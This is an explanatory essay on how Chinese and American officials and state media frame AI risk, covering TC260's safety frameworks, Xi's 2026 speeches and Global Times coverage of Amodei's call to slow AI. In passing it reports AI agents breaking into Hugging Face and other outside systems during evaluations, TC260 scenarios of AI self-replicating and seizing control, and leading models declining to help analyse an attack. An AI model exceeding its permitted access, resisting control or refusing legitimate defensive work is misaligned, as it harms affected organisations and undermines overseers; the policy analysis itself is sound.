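# How governments and state media describe AI risk, and what this does to international agreement

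## What is framing, and which statements speak for a state?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of diplomacy in the 2020s. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable systems, and governments on every inhabited continent have published strategies, laws or warnings about them. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that the most advanced systems could do catastrophic harm. Governments have found it much harder to agree on what that harm would be, who would cause it and what to do about it. State media are outlets that a government or ruling party owns or directs, such as China's Xinhua and Russia's TASS. They carry their government's description of AI risk abroad, often in stronger terms.

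Judging whether these descriptions help or hinder agreement on AI safety requires a way to analyze them and some sense of whose words commit a government.

### The four parts of a frame

Scholars of communication call such a description a frame. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable in a text to promote a particular definition of a problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters covering foreign news during the cold war presented certain civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

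What a writer leaves out can matter as much as what they include. Entman cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent of people when the descriptions mentioned lives saved, but by 22 percent when they mentioned deaths instead.

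Researchers can rarely test political texts this cleanly, and finding a frame in a text does not prove that it affects readers. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, studied 22 European strategy documents and found that their writers combined fear with hope to create urgency. The researchers' interviews and observation of drafting committees suggest that this was deliberate. The study did not measure what readers felt or did.

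In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW on a July 2026 incident in which models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, while OpenAI was evaluating them. Hugging Face wanted help analysing the attack, but leading American models declined because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Governments repeatedly use four frames when they talk about AI, and these facts can be described differently under each.

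| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: AI is a contest that one country will win | An American firm had to rely on a Chinese model | Rules that slow American developers | Dependence on a rival is reckless | Build faster at home |
| Containment: safety rules and controls serve to hold rivals back | Western governments restrict a model that proved useful | Prejudice and technology barriers | The restrictions are unfair | Lift the barriers |
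| Shared danger: AI threatens all countries and none can remove the threat alone | An AI system attacked an outside organisation | Capabilities have outrun governance everywhere | Every government that ignores this is negligent | Common rules and joint work on incidents |
| Development: exclusion from AI's benefits is the main risk | Defenders without strong models are helpless | A few firms and countries hold the technology | The concentration is unjust | Wide access, open models, training |

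The race row is an illustration, but the other rows resemble published statements. In *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Chen, Tao and Chen (2026) wrote that some American political elites had long viewed Chinese models with prejudice, and quoted experts who said that building barriers cannot address global risks. This mostly fits the containment frame, although the same experts called for international cooperation. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, a signed opinion article in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, argued that nations must cooperate because AI's capabilities are outpacing its governance. The closest match to the development row came from Clem Delangue, chief executive of the American company Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models.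 Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted him calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere."

The race frame was in use long before it was applied to AI. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, traced it through American alarm at Soviet space technology in the 1950s and at Japanese industry in the 1980s. The economist Paul Krugman objected to it in 1994, arguing that countries do not compete as companies do and that an advance made in one country can benefit many others.

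### Which risk?

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "risk", which officials use for at least five different things. Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance to plan a cyberattack or design a biological weapon. Accidents are harms that no person intended, and the most serious kind is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot stop. Military use covers AI in weapons, targeting and command, and the danger that it speeds up a crisis. Political instability includes fabricated videos, mass persuasion and sudden unemployment; some governments worry about fair elections, while others worry about keeping power. Economic exclusion means that countries without chips, models or skilled people fall further behind.

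The Hugging Face break-in looks like misuse because it was a hack, but OpenAI described it as an accident. The label matters because the remedies can conflict. A government that fears misuse will want to restrict access to strong models, while one that fears exclusion will want to widen it. In Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered a question about the global AI race by asking for an "equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment for AI development". Both governments could sign a communiqué about "addressing AI risks" while planning opposite policies.

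### When a risk becomes a matter of security

Officials can also move an issue out of ordinary politics through securitization, a concept from the Copenhagen School of international relations. It means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* treats saying "security" as an act, like making a promise or a bet. When state representatives call an issue a matter of security, in this account, they claim a special right to use whatever means are necessary. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) warns that the response may then escape legal and political control.

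An official can securitize a real threat or an invented one. The theory concerns only what the claim permits if the audience accepts it, not whether the threat is real.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to 25 American texts. They distinguished threat language, which names an adversary and calls for urgent defence, from risk language, which concerns the causes of possible harm and calls for precaution and regulation. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the President and Congress, mentioned China 696 times in its report. Militarization accounted for 10.67 percent of the passages coded in that report, against 1.60 percent in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Regulation accounted for 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. These counts are crude, and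 Entman had warned against treating every mention of a term as equally influential, but the gap is wide enough to show that two bodies of one government described AI differently.

The researchers also asked whether the nation or humanity needs protecting. They prefer risk language and expect that a focus on defeating rivals will make cooperation harder. But they concede that a government acting for selfish reasons can make everyone safer. For example, a government that fears AI will help someone build a biological weapon may tighten the screening of DNA orders, which also benefits its neighbours.

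### What governments can agree to

The remedy in a frame can range from a shared expectation to a treaty with inspections, and the term "international agreement" is too loose to distinguish between them. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether written into law or not. For example, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no treaty that the nuclear-armed states have joined forbids it outright. A confidence-building measure lowers mistrust without limiting what anyone may build. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, did not require either side to give up any missiles.

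A verified agreement also lets the parties check, by inspection or technical means, that the others are keeping their word. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. A binding treaty does not by itself assure the parties that the others are complying. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

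### Who speaks for China?

A proposed remedy means little unless the speaker can commit the state. Foreign readers most often misjudge this with Chinese sources, because the Communist Party supervises nearly all the media and so every outlet can seem to speak for the government. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* (2026) describes a system of "public opinion guidance" in which the press exists to serve the Party's goals. But Party supervision of an outlet does not mean that the government wrote what it publishes.

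Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, gives the greatest policymaking authority to documents that the leadership approves collectively. Drafters of a Party Congress report work through several thousand suggested revisions over a year. Speeches by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, stand close beside these documents, since officials must bring their own regulations into line with them. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) also counts statements by ministry spokespeople as highly authoritative. Putting the two guides together gives roughly this order:

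| Text | What a reader can take from it |
|---|---|
| Party Congress reports, Central Committee decisions, five-year plans; speeches by Xi | Settled policy and its direction |
| Ministry position papers, then spokespeople's remarks | The government's position on the matter at hand |
| People's Daily editorials, then its "commentator" articles | Views that the Party's Central Committee has approved |
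| People's Daily articles under the pen name Zhong Sheng | The official line on foreign affairs, with less certain backing |
| Signed articles by officials or scholars | One view within the permitted debate |
| Global Times commentary and interviews with experts | What the authorities tolerate, and perhaps what they want to hint |

Two of these rankings are open to dispute. A People's Daily editorial could stand above a ministry in institutional rank, because it speaks for the Central Committee. CSIS's *Original Source* calls the paper the designated platform for the Party's official views. Ministries come first here because their diplomats do the negotiating. The ranking of Zhong Sheng, which the Lowy Institute sees as a tool of deliberate "narrative shaping", is also disputable. Wang treats its articles as authoritative, if often alarmist, but the China scholar Michael Swaine later judged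 them to be at best a prominent kind of non-authoritative source, according to The China Project.

The status of Global Times is clearer. It belongs to the People's Daily but funds itself, and The China Project, citing Swaine, quotes the analyst Alice Miller as saying that nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense. Western editors have nevertheless used its editorials for headlines about what "state media" want, including a Guardian headline about taking Taiwan by force. The paper is still worth reading because, as the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project, such outlets reveal domestic pressure that the government has chosen to allow. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”* adds that the authorities have used Global Times to send deliberately vague signals that they can disown.

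A statement's authority depends more on who said it than on which outlet published it. If Global Times accurately quotes a ministry spokesperson, the quote has the ministry's authority, but the reporter's own sentences do not.

Party leaders announce policy in fixed phrases, or *tifa*, and officials show loyalty by repeating them exactly. A phrase's importance depends on whether it enters the major documents and whether officials elsewhere take it up. Wang warns against counting words in a single document instead. Many analysts did this with the 2022 Party Congress report, concluding that security had gained importance over other policies because the word appeared 91 times, up from 54 in the previous report.

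### Russia and the United States

TASS is a state-owned news agency, and RT is a broadcaster that the Russian state finances to reach foreign audiences. When TASS quotes President Putin, the Kremlin's spokesman or the foreign ministry, it is a convenient record of an official position, though the texts that the Kremlin and the ministry publish themselves are a better source. A TASS interview with an academic does not commit the government to anything. RT is less closely tied to official policy, and its opinion columns carry a notice that the views are the author's own. State control makes it unlikely that either outlet would campaign for long against the Kremlin's wishes, so a theme that RT repeats for months is fair evidence of what the Russian government wants foreigners to hear, though it is poor evidence of which agreements the government would sign.

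The United States has no close equivalent. The US government funds Voice of America, but the law protects the broadcaster's journalists from official interference, and the newspapers and television channels that favour a president are private businesses. Readers have to rely on the government's own texts instead. Executive orders direct federal agencies, and strategies set out what an administration intends. Agency releases and readouts (a government's summaries of its own meetings) show how officials want others to understand a decision. A president's remarks and social media posts come from the highest office but may not have been reviewed. All of these can quickly go out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

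Foreign readers can overrate the authority of American sources, just as Western editors overrate that of Global Times. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. The commission advises Congress and cannot commit the government to anything. The heads of AI companies cannot do so either, even when foreign reports treat them as speaking for the United States.

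### What gets lost between languages

Even an authoritative statement can change before it reaches readers. On 14 September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to calls by American AI executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI to slow AI development. Xinhua published at least three versions of his response in just over six hours.

The earliest, Xinhua's *Распространение нарративов об угрозах со стороны искусственного интеллекта не отвечает интересам* (2026), reported in Russian that Guo objected to "spreading narratives about threats". It mentioned Amodei's fear of losing control of the technology but omitted his views on China. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) used the harsher term "fear-mongering" in English. It reported Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage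 in AI would endanger American national security, but did not mention loss of control. Xinhua's *Нагнетание страха лишь помешает эффективному глобальному управлению ИИ* (2026) then gave Russian readers a second account, which used the phrase "whipping up fear" and included the argument about China.

Someone who saw only the earliest version could conclude that Beijing dismisses the danger of losing control of AI. The English version reads more like a rejection of American talk of rivalry. Readers can't tell from Guo's quoted words which reading is right, because the difference comes from what Xinhua's editors placed around them.

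Mao Ning's remark in June was also presented in different ways. Xinhua presented it as an answer to a query about the AI race, whereas Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) presented it as a response to "Western media hype". The Global Times page also translates the remark in two ways, as a demand that AI "should not be owned by major countries" and as something closer to a statement of fact, that it "is not the exclusive domain of major powers". It is safest to start from the ministry's Chinese transcript, including the question, but a translator must still choose an English word for *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security".

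## What does the Chinese government say could go wrong with AI?

The fullest official account of AI risk comes from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which drafts cybersecurity standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. TC260 published the first version in 2024, almost two years before Xi Jinping spoke in public about losing control of AI. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* separates risks inherent in the technology from risks that arise when people use it. Most of the inherent risks are engineering faults, such as unreliable output, poisoned training data and models whose workings nobody can explain, but this group also includes foreign export restrictions on chips and software. The risks of use range from phishing emails to the loss of human control over AI.

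Two entries describe catastrophes. In one, AI makes it much easier for people without expertise to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons and missiles". In the other, AI systems gather resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". The takeover scenario is a single sentence at the end of the list, under "ethical risks", just after an entry on changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education.

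### What version 2.0 changed

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, summarises it in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The summary describes a new third category of "derivative" risks, which are the wider effects of mass adoption on society and the environment, including lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and harm to education.

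*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in the new version and lists the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the areas that changed most. Version 1.0 already had an entry on these weapons, so TC260 mainly added an explanation of how the harm would come about. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which include the basic science behind such weapons. Some models can also look up documents while composing an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The drafters argue that this combination could let extremists progress from acquiring knowledge to making and using a weapon. China Daily (2025) carried this passage in English. The proposed remedy barely changed, and in both versions TC260 tells developers to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training.

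The treatment of open models is newer. Anyone can download the weights of an open model (the numbers it learned in training) and modify it. In 2024 TC260 warned only that flaws in a base model pass to whatever people build on it. Version 2.0 applies this to open models specifically and adds that they make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject. They are less impressed by the countermeasure, which amounts to asking developers to assess the spread of flaws more thoroughly. A stronger remedy would have been awkward because Chinese companies had released many open models with their government's support.

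The first version said vaguely that AI was transforming "traditional views on employment". The second predicts "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". It also warns that people who rely on AI could lose the ability to study and create independently.

TC260 also rewrote the takeover scenario, which now begins with a sudden leap in machine intelligence beyond expectations. The system then acquires resources and copies itself, much as before. A new principle calls for strictly preventing uncontrolled risks that threaten humanity's survival. An appendix says that humans must keep the final decision at critical stages, and the drafters suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, considered this one of the most important updates because it brought existential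 risks into policy.

Version 2.0 also introduces five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Regulators are to assign a level based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The scheme is still rather abstract, and TC260 leaves each sector's regulator to adapt it. Because two of the three factors concern deployment, the scheme seems better suited to a chatbot with millions of users than to a powerful model that has not yet been released.

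The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also guidance rather than regulation, but they expect Chinese officials to turn theirs into technical standards much faster. Events since the first version offer some support for this. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading.

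How strongly the document shows what officials think depends partly on its intended audience. TC260 supplied an official English translation of both versions and tied the first to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which suggests a diplomatic purpose. But officials launched version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting at which China promoted a different AI initiative. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the drafters were writing mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. That makes the passages on catastrophe harder to dismiss as messages for foreigners. TC260 has kept working on the list. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, covered a version 3.0 in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* in September 2026.

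### Censorship in the same list

The documents cover threats to political control as well as bioweapons and self-replication. The first risk of use listed in version 1.0 is that AI-generated content could threaten "national security, ideological security" and citizens' lives and property. Ideological security is the Party's term for protecting its doctrine and authority from rival ideas. Another entry covers "cognitive warfare", in which AI spreads fake news, interferes in other countries' affairs and lets automated accounts set the agenda online. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), an account of version 2.0 in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, also mentions risks to human survival and disinformation within a few lines of each other.

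The government's concern about politically sensitive content has much more legal force than its concerns about weapons and AI takeover. According to Sheehan and Singer, controlling such content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, while privacy, discrimination and jobs have been secondary. The passages on weapons and takeover appear in non-binding guidance.

Chinese officials probably see both AI catastrophe and banned content as failures of control. Sheehan and Singer suggest this when they write that AI escaping human control would also escape the Party's. The talk of catastrophe is unlikely to be a cover for censorship, because the Party already has binding content rules and doesn't need warnings about self-replicating machines to justify them.

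The technical measures overlap as well. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, reproduces version 2.0's description of "safety guardrails", which are rules and classifiers that inspect a model's inputs and outputs and block whatever developers do not want. A company could use the same filter to refuse requests for a nerve gas recipe and questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. A foreign government that shared methods for making models refuse dangerous requests would therefore also be helping with censorship, even if it did not intend to.

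### What Xi said in 2026

TC260's documents show what Chinese experts and regulators have considered. Xi's speeches carry far more authority but contain much less detail. Other leaders had already warned about AI. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called unrestrained AI competition a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that Ding also compared safety to brakes, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could lose control if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), a machine-written summary.

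Three of Xi's own speeches that year dealt with the risks of new technology:

| Date and audience | Position of risk in the speech | Dangers named | "Loss of control"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January, Politburo | Last of five points | Loss of control, ethical failures and data abuse in new industries generally | Yes, though the public learned of it later |
| 8 July, Chinese scientists | Last of six points | The "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies | No |
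| 17 July, World AI Conference in Shanghai | Second of four points, and again near the end | "Inherent and secondary risks", abuse, malicious use, loss of control | Yes |

The January session covered future industries, including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots. In Xinhua's summary, which CSIS translated as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi asked officials only to "guard against related risks". The full speech, which the Party journal Qiushi printed months later, was stronger. In it, Xi asked officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, and the first he named was technological loss of control. Xinhua's editors may have left out loss of control deliberately, but they also left out ethical failures and data abuse, so they could have just been shortening the text. Xi's remark is significant mainly because he made it to China's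 top leaders behind closed doors, where he had no foreign audience to impress.

On 8 July Xi told scientists that the double-edged effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly apparent. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a change of tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That is a reasonable reading of "increasingly apparent", but it relies heavily on one sentence. In the Chinese text printed by Hubei Daily (2026), Xi doesn't identify any harm that AI has done, and the remedies he lists, such as ethical standards and emergency response, apply to the life sciences too. In the same section, he asks scientists to help increase China's influence over international rules. Earlier in the speech, he lists AI first among the frontier fields where he wants major national projects.

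The Shanghai keynote is the most explicit of the three. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked governments to set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He had called for monitoring, warning and response in nearly the same words at a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, as Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* recorded, but the explicit mention of losing control of AI was new.

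Right after appealing for human control, Xi called on countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". In an Associated Press report, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Ng and Chan (2026) interpreted this as a complaint about American limits on sharing technology. The speech therefore combines the shared-danger and containment frames. It also makes considerable use of the development frame, since Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places and warned of a "new historical injustice" if the AI divide persists. He spends a few sentences on risk and presents safety as a condition for moving fast. He wants the "fine steed of AI" to gallop with "both speed and stability", which resembles Ding's point about brakes.

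### The vocabulary of control

Much of the disagreement about these speeches comes from a few Chinese words. One is *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. Early in the keynote, Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English translation is "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a machine translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, has "When algorithms take part in decision-making, how is safety to be guaranteed?"

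An English reader who sees "security" is likely to think of hackers, hostile states or public order, and to expect a security ministry to deal with them. "Safety" is more likely to suggest an algorithm that misdiagnoses a patient or approves the wrong target, and a remedy such as better testing. Both translations are valid, though the neighbouring questions, about living with thinking machines and keeping up with ethical problems, perhaps fit "safety" a little better. Xi's official translators were also inconsistent, writing "secure and controllable" in one passage and "safe, secure and controllable" in another.

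The ambiguity also affects Xi's complaint about overstretching national security, which is *guojia anquan* in Chinese. In the same paragraph, he asked governments to protect *anquan* and to stop stretching it. In English, AI safety and national security can sound like separate subjects, with separate experts and negotiations. Chinese speakers use one word for both, which makes it natural to treat an export control as a question of AI *anquan*. TC260 did so in 2024 when it listed supply-chain disruption among AI's inherent risks.

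*Kekong*, "controllable", is just as flexible. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published a *Forum* on the keynote in which Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A chip can be controllable in the last sense just because no foreign government can cut off its supply. So the official slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" is weak evidence of concern about runaway AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* interpreted this slogan as a sign of such concern when it appeared in an essay on national security, but the slogan would also suit a policy of buying Chinese software.

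*Shikong*, "loss of control", has no established definition for AI in Chinese literature, according to the Tsinghua glossary, and the examples the glossary collects differ widely. In version 2.0, TC260 uses *shikong* for terrorists getting hold of knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That is misuse by people, which English-speaking specialists usually distinguish from loss of control. TC260's heading for the scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and competes with humanity uses a different phrase, *tuoli renlei kongzhi*, "breaking away from human control". A Chinese white paper on AI agents, also quoted in the glossary, uses *shikong* for an agent that leaves its intended course because its objective was badly specified or its resources were mismanaged.

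Li Qiang, the military law scholar who wrote the glossary (not the premier of the same name), proposes that the term cover cases where a system fails to pursue the objectives humans intended, or where humans cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Safety researchers elsewhere use the term in a similar way. However, this is only one scholar's proposal, and Xi did not say which meaning he had in mind.

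Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (*neisheng he yansheng fengxian*) has attracted attention for a similar reason. Arcesati thinks that "inherent" could show concern about flaws in the design of models. The wording closely matches TC260's categories, since the committee's translators render *yansheng* as "derivative". If Xi was borrowing from the committee, "inherent" covers opaque, biased and unreliable models, and possibly interrupted chip supplies. It would not obviously cover a takeover, which TC260 listed in version 1.0 under the ethical risks of using AI. The phrase does suggest that Xi's speechwriters had read the experts' work, but it is weaker evidence of whether Xi fears a machine that resists its operators.

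### Do Chinese leaders fear misaligned AI?

Safety researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend, for instance because training rewarded the wrong behaviour. If it were capable enough, it might deceive its operators or resist being switched off. In the DigiChina forum, Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders have this in mind. She accepts that the keynote contained Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, but points to an essay that the Party's leading theory journal published the day before. The essay uses a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. On that view, a society could lose control if people stopped deciding things for themselves, even if its machines did exactly what their makers wanted.

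This reading explains why Chinese documents list AI takeover alongside censorship, changing family values and the decline of independent study. It also fits Xi's preferred remedies of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Governments use these against floods and epidemics, and they do not require any theory of why a machine might disobey.

It doesn't explain the detail in TC260's work as easily. Acquiring resources and self-replication are standard concerns of safety researchers, and a one-click shutdown would do little about intellectual laziness. Some experts close to the leadership clearly know the technical argument. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned a few months later that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's Shanghai conference reported. In February 2026 a think tank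 under China's industry ministry added self-awareness, deception and loss of control to its safety tests for models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Leaders may not accept what they hear in briefings, however.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group focuses on why Xi raised the subject so prominently in 2026. In the forum, Lu argues that while Chinese models lagged behind American ones, Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are nearing the frontier, Beijing has taken a more forward-looking position. Lu attributes this partly to reputation, because a country that wants to lead on AI and sell it abroad has to show that it understands what foreign scientists and governments worry about. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

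Lu's account fits the timing well. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference at which Xi spoke. Xi's request on 8 July for more influence over international rules also supports the point about reputation. But TC260 was already writing about AI seizing control in 2024, when Chinese models were further behind. Safety also came last in the speeches in January and on 8 July, and moved up to second only in Xi's Shanghai speech. The new emphasis may be meant for foreigners, or a speech devoted to AI may just have had more room for safety.

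The two readings are compatible, since Arcesati asks what the leaders mean and Lu asks why they now say it more forcefully. The evidence fits a leadership that is paying more attention to a danger it has not yet defined. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* similarly said in May 2026 that safety had risen much higher on the agenda but that the government had not made up its mind. Official experts also differ about urgency. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a large state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) could escape control, but gave this medium-to-low priority because it thought the event unlikely in the near term.

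MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, reports that Xi warned in Shanghai that AI could escape human control. Its quotation joins the start of one sentence to the end of the next, leaving out Xi's remarks about developing AI for good and supervising it precisely. The quoted words are genuine, but the cut makes loss of control sound like the main subject of the passage. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the whole theme as propaganda, given what Xi told the Politburo in private.

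Later decisions should help show which reading of the speech is right. Arcesati suggests watching whether it leads to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese developers may publish, even though Xi repeated his support for open-source AI. Stricter testing alone would not settle the question, because a regulator can test a model for forbidden opinions as easily as for attempts to copy itself.

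If the United States and China both signed a statement about preventing "loss of control", American officials might have a deceptive model in mind while their Chinese counterparts thought of terrorists, faulty robots or the Party's authority. A text that named particular behaviours, such as self-replication or acquiring resources without permission, would make such a misunderstanding less likely. TC260 has already included both behaviours in official Chinese documents.

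## How do China's officials and state media portray Western safety efforts?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, published a call for caution on AI. The next day, a Global Times commentary called it a "Cold War playbook", although Chinese regulators list AI takeover and AI-assisted weapons among their own concerns.

### What Amodei asked for

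Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and progress might soon outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

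The plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

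Chinese media concentrated on a different part of the essay. Amodei urged Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, to crack down on "distillation" (training a model on a stronger model's answers) and to keep hackers from stealing model weights. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which People's Daily Online reprinted, quotes Amodei's hope that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha, reports two further conditions: any agreement with China would need strict verification, and a global slowdown should, at least in the near term, protect the lead of the United States and its allies.

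The accusation of containment has some basis in Amodei's text. He treats a lead over China as a safety margin, because a country that is well ahead can slow down and still be first. Chinese commentators see safety as an excuse for seeking that lead. Chip controls would serve a country with either motive. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's view in an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power, Lee asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

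### A Global Times report, piece by piece

The containment frame is easiest to see in Chen's (2026) news report on the American debate, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, which Global Times published on 14 September. Chen acknowledged the danger, writing that leading American companies had repeatedly disclosed safety risks over the previous month and that AI systems seemed to be starting to act outside the limits their developers intended.

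In one example, Anthropic had found four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In another, the company had documented criminals and others misusing Claude for cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and work on biological and conventional weapons. In a third, OpenAI had announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework, meaning the model could open new routes to severe harm. Chen does not dispute any of these examples or call them hype.

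But the report leaves out the Hugging Face break-in, which worried Amodei most, and any Chinese connection to the misuse of Claude. Three days earlier, according to Guancha, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had condemned claims about China by American politicians and AI companies as distortions and smears.

Chen blames Washington, citing President Trump's remark that whoever wins AI "wins" and House Speaker Mike Johnson's statement that Congress would not take the lead on regulating AI safety. The report fairly notes that both men also mentioned "guardrails". Xin Qiang, an American studies scholar at Fudan University, argues in the report that Americans fear China will catch up if they slow down, so containing China takes up attention that should go to safety. Trump's and Johnson's words give this argument some support. Chen does not ask whether Chinese companies feel the same pressure.

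The other expert is Ma Jihua, a technology industry analyst, who says the United States will not be able to constrain China's progress. Neither man is a safety researcher, and neither comments on the incidents Chen lists.

The coverage includes one sentence on Amodei, which says that he wants to slow AI development only as far as the United States can keep its lead, and that he considers a Chinese advantage a security risk. It omits the outside evaluators, Anthropic's commitment to admit them, and the step that involves coordinating with China. The foreign ministry's criticism of "fear-mongering" follows immediately.

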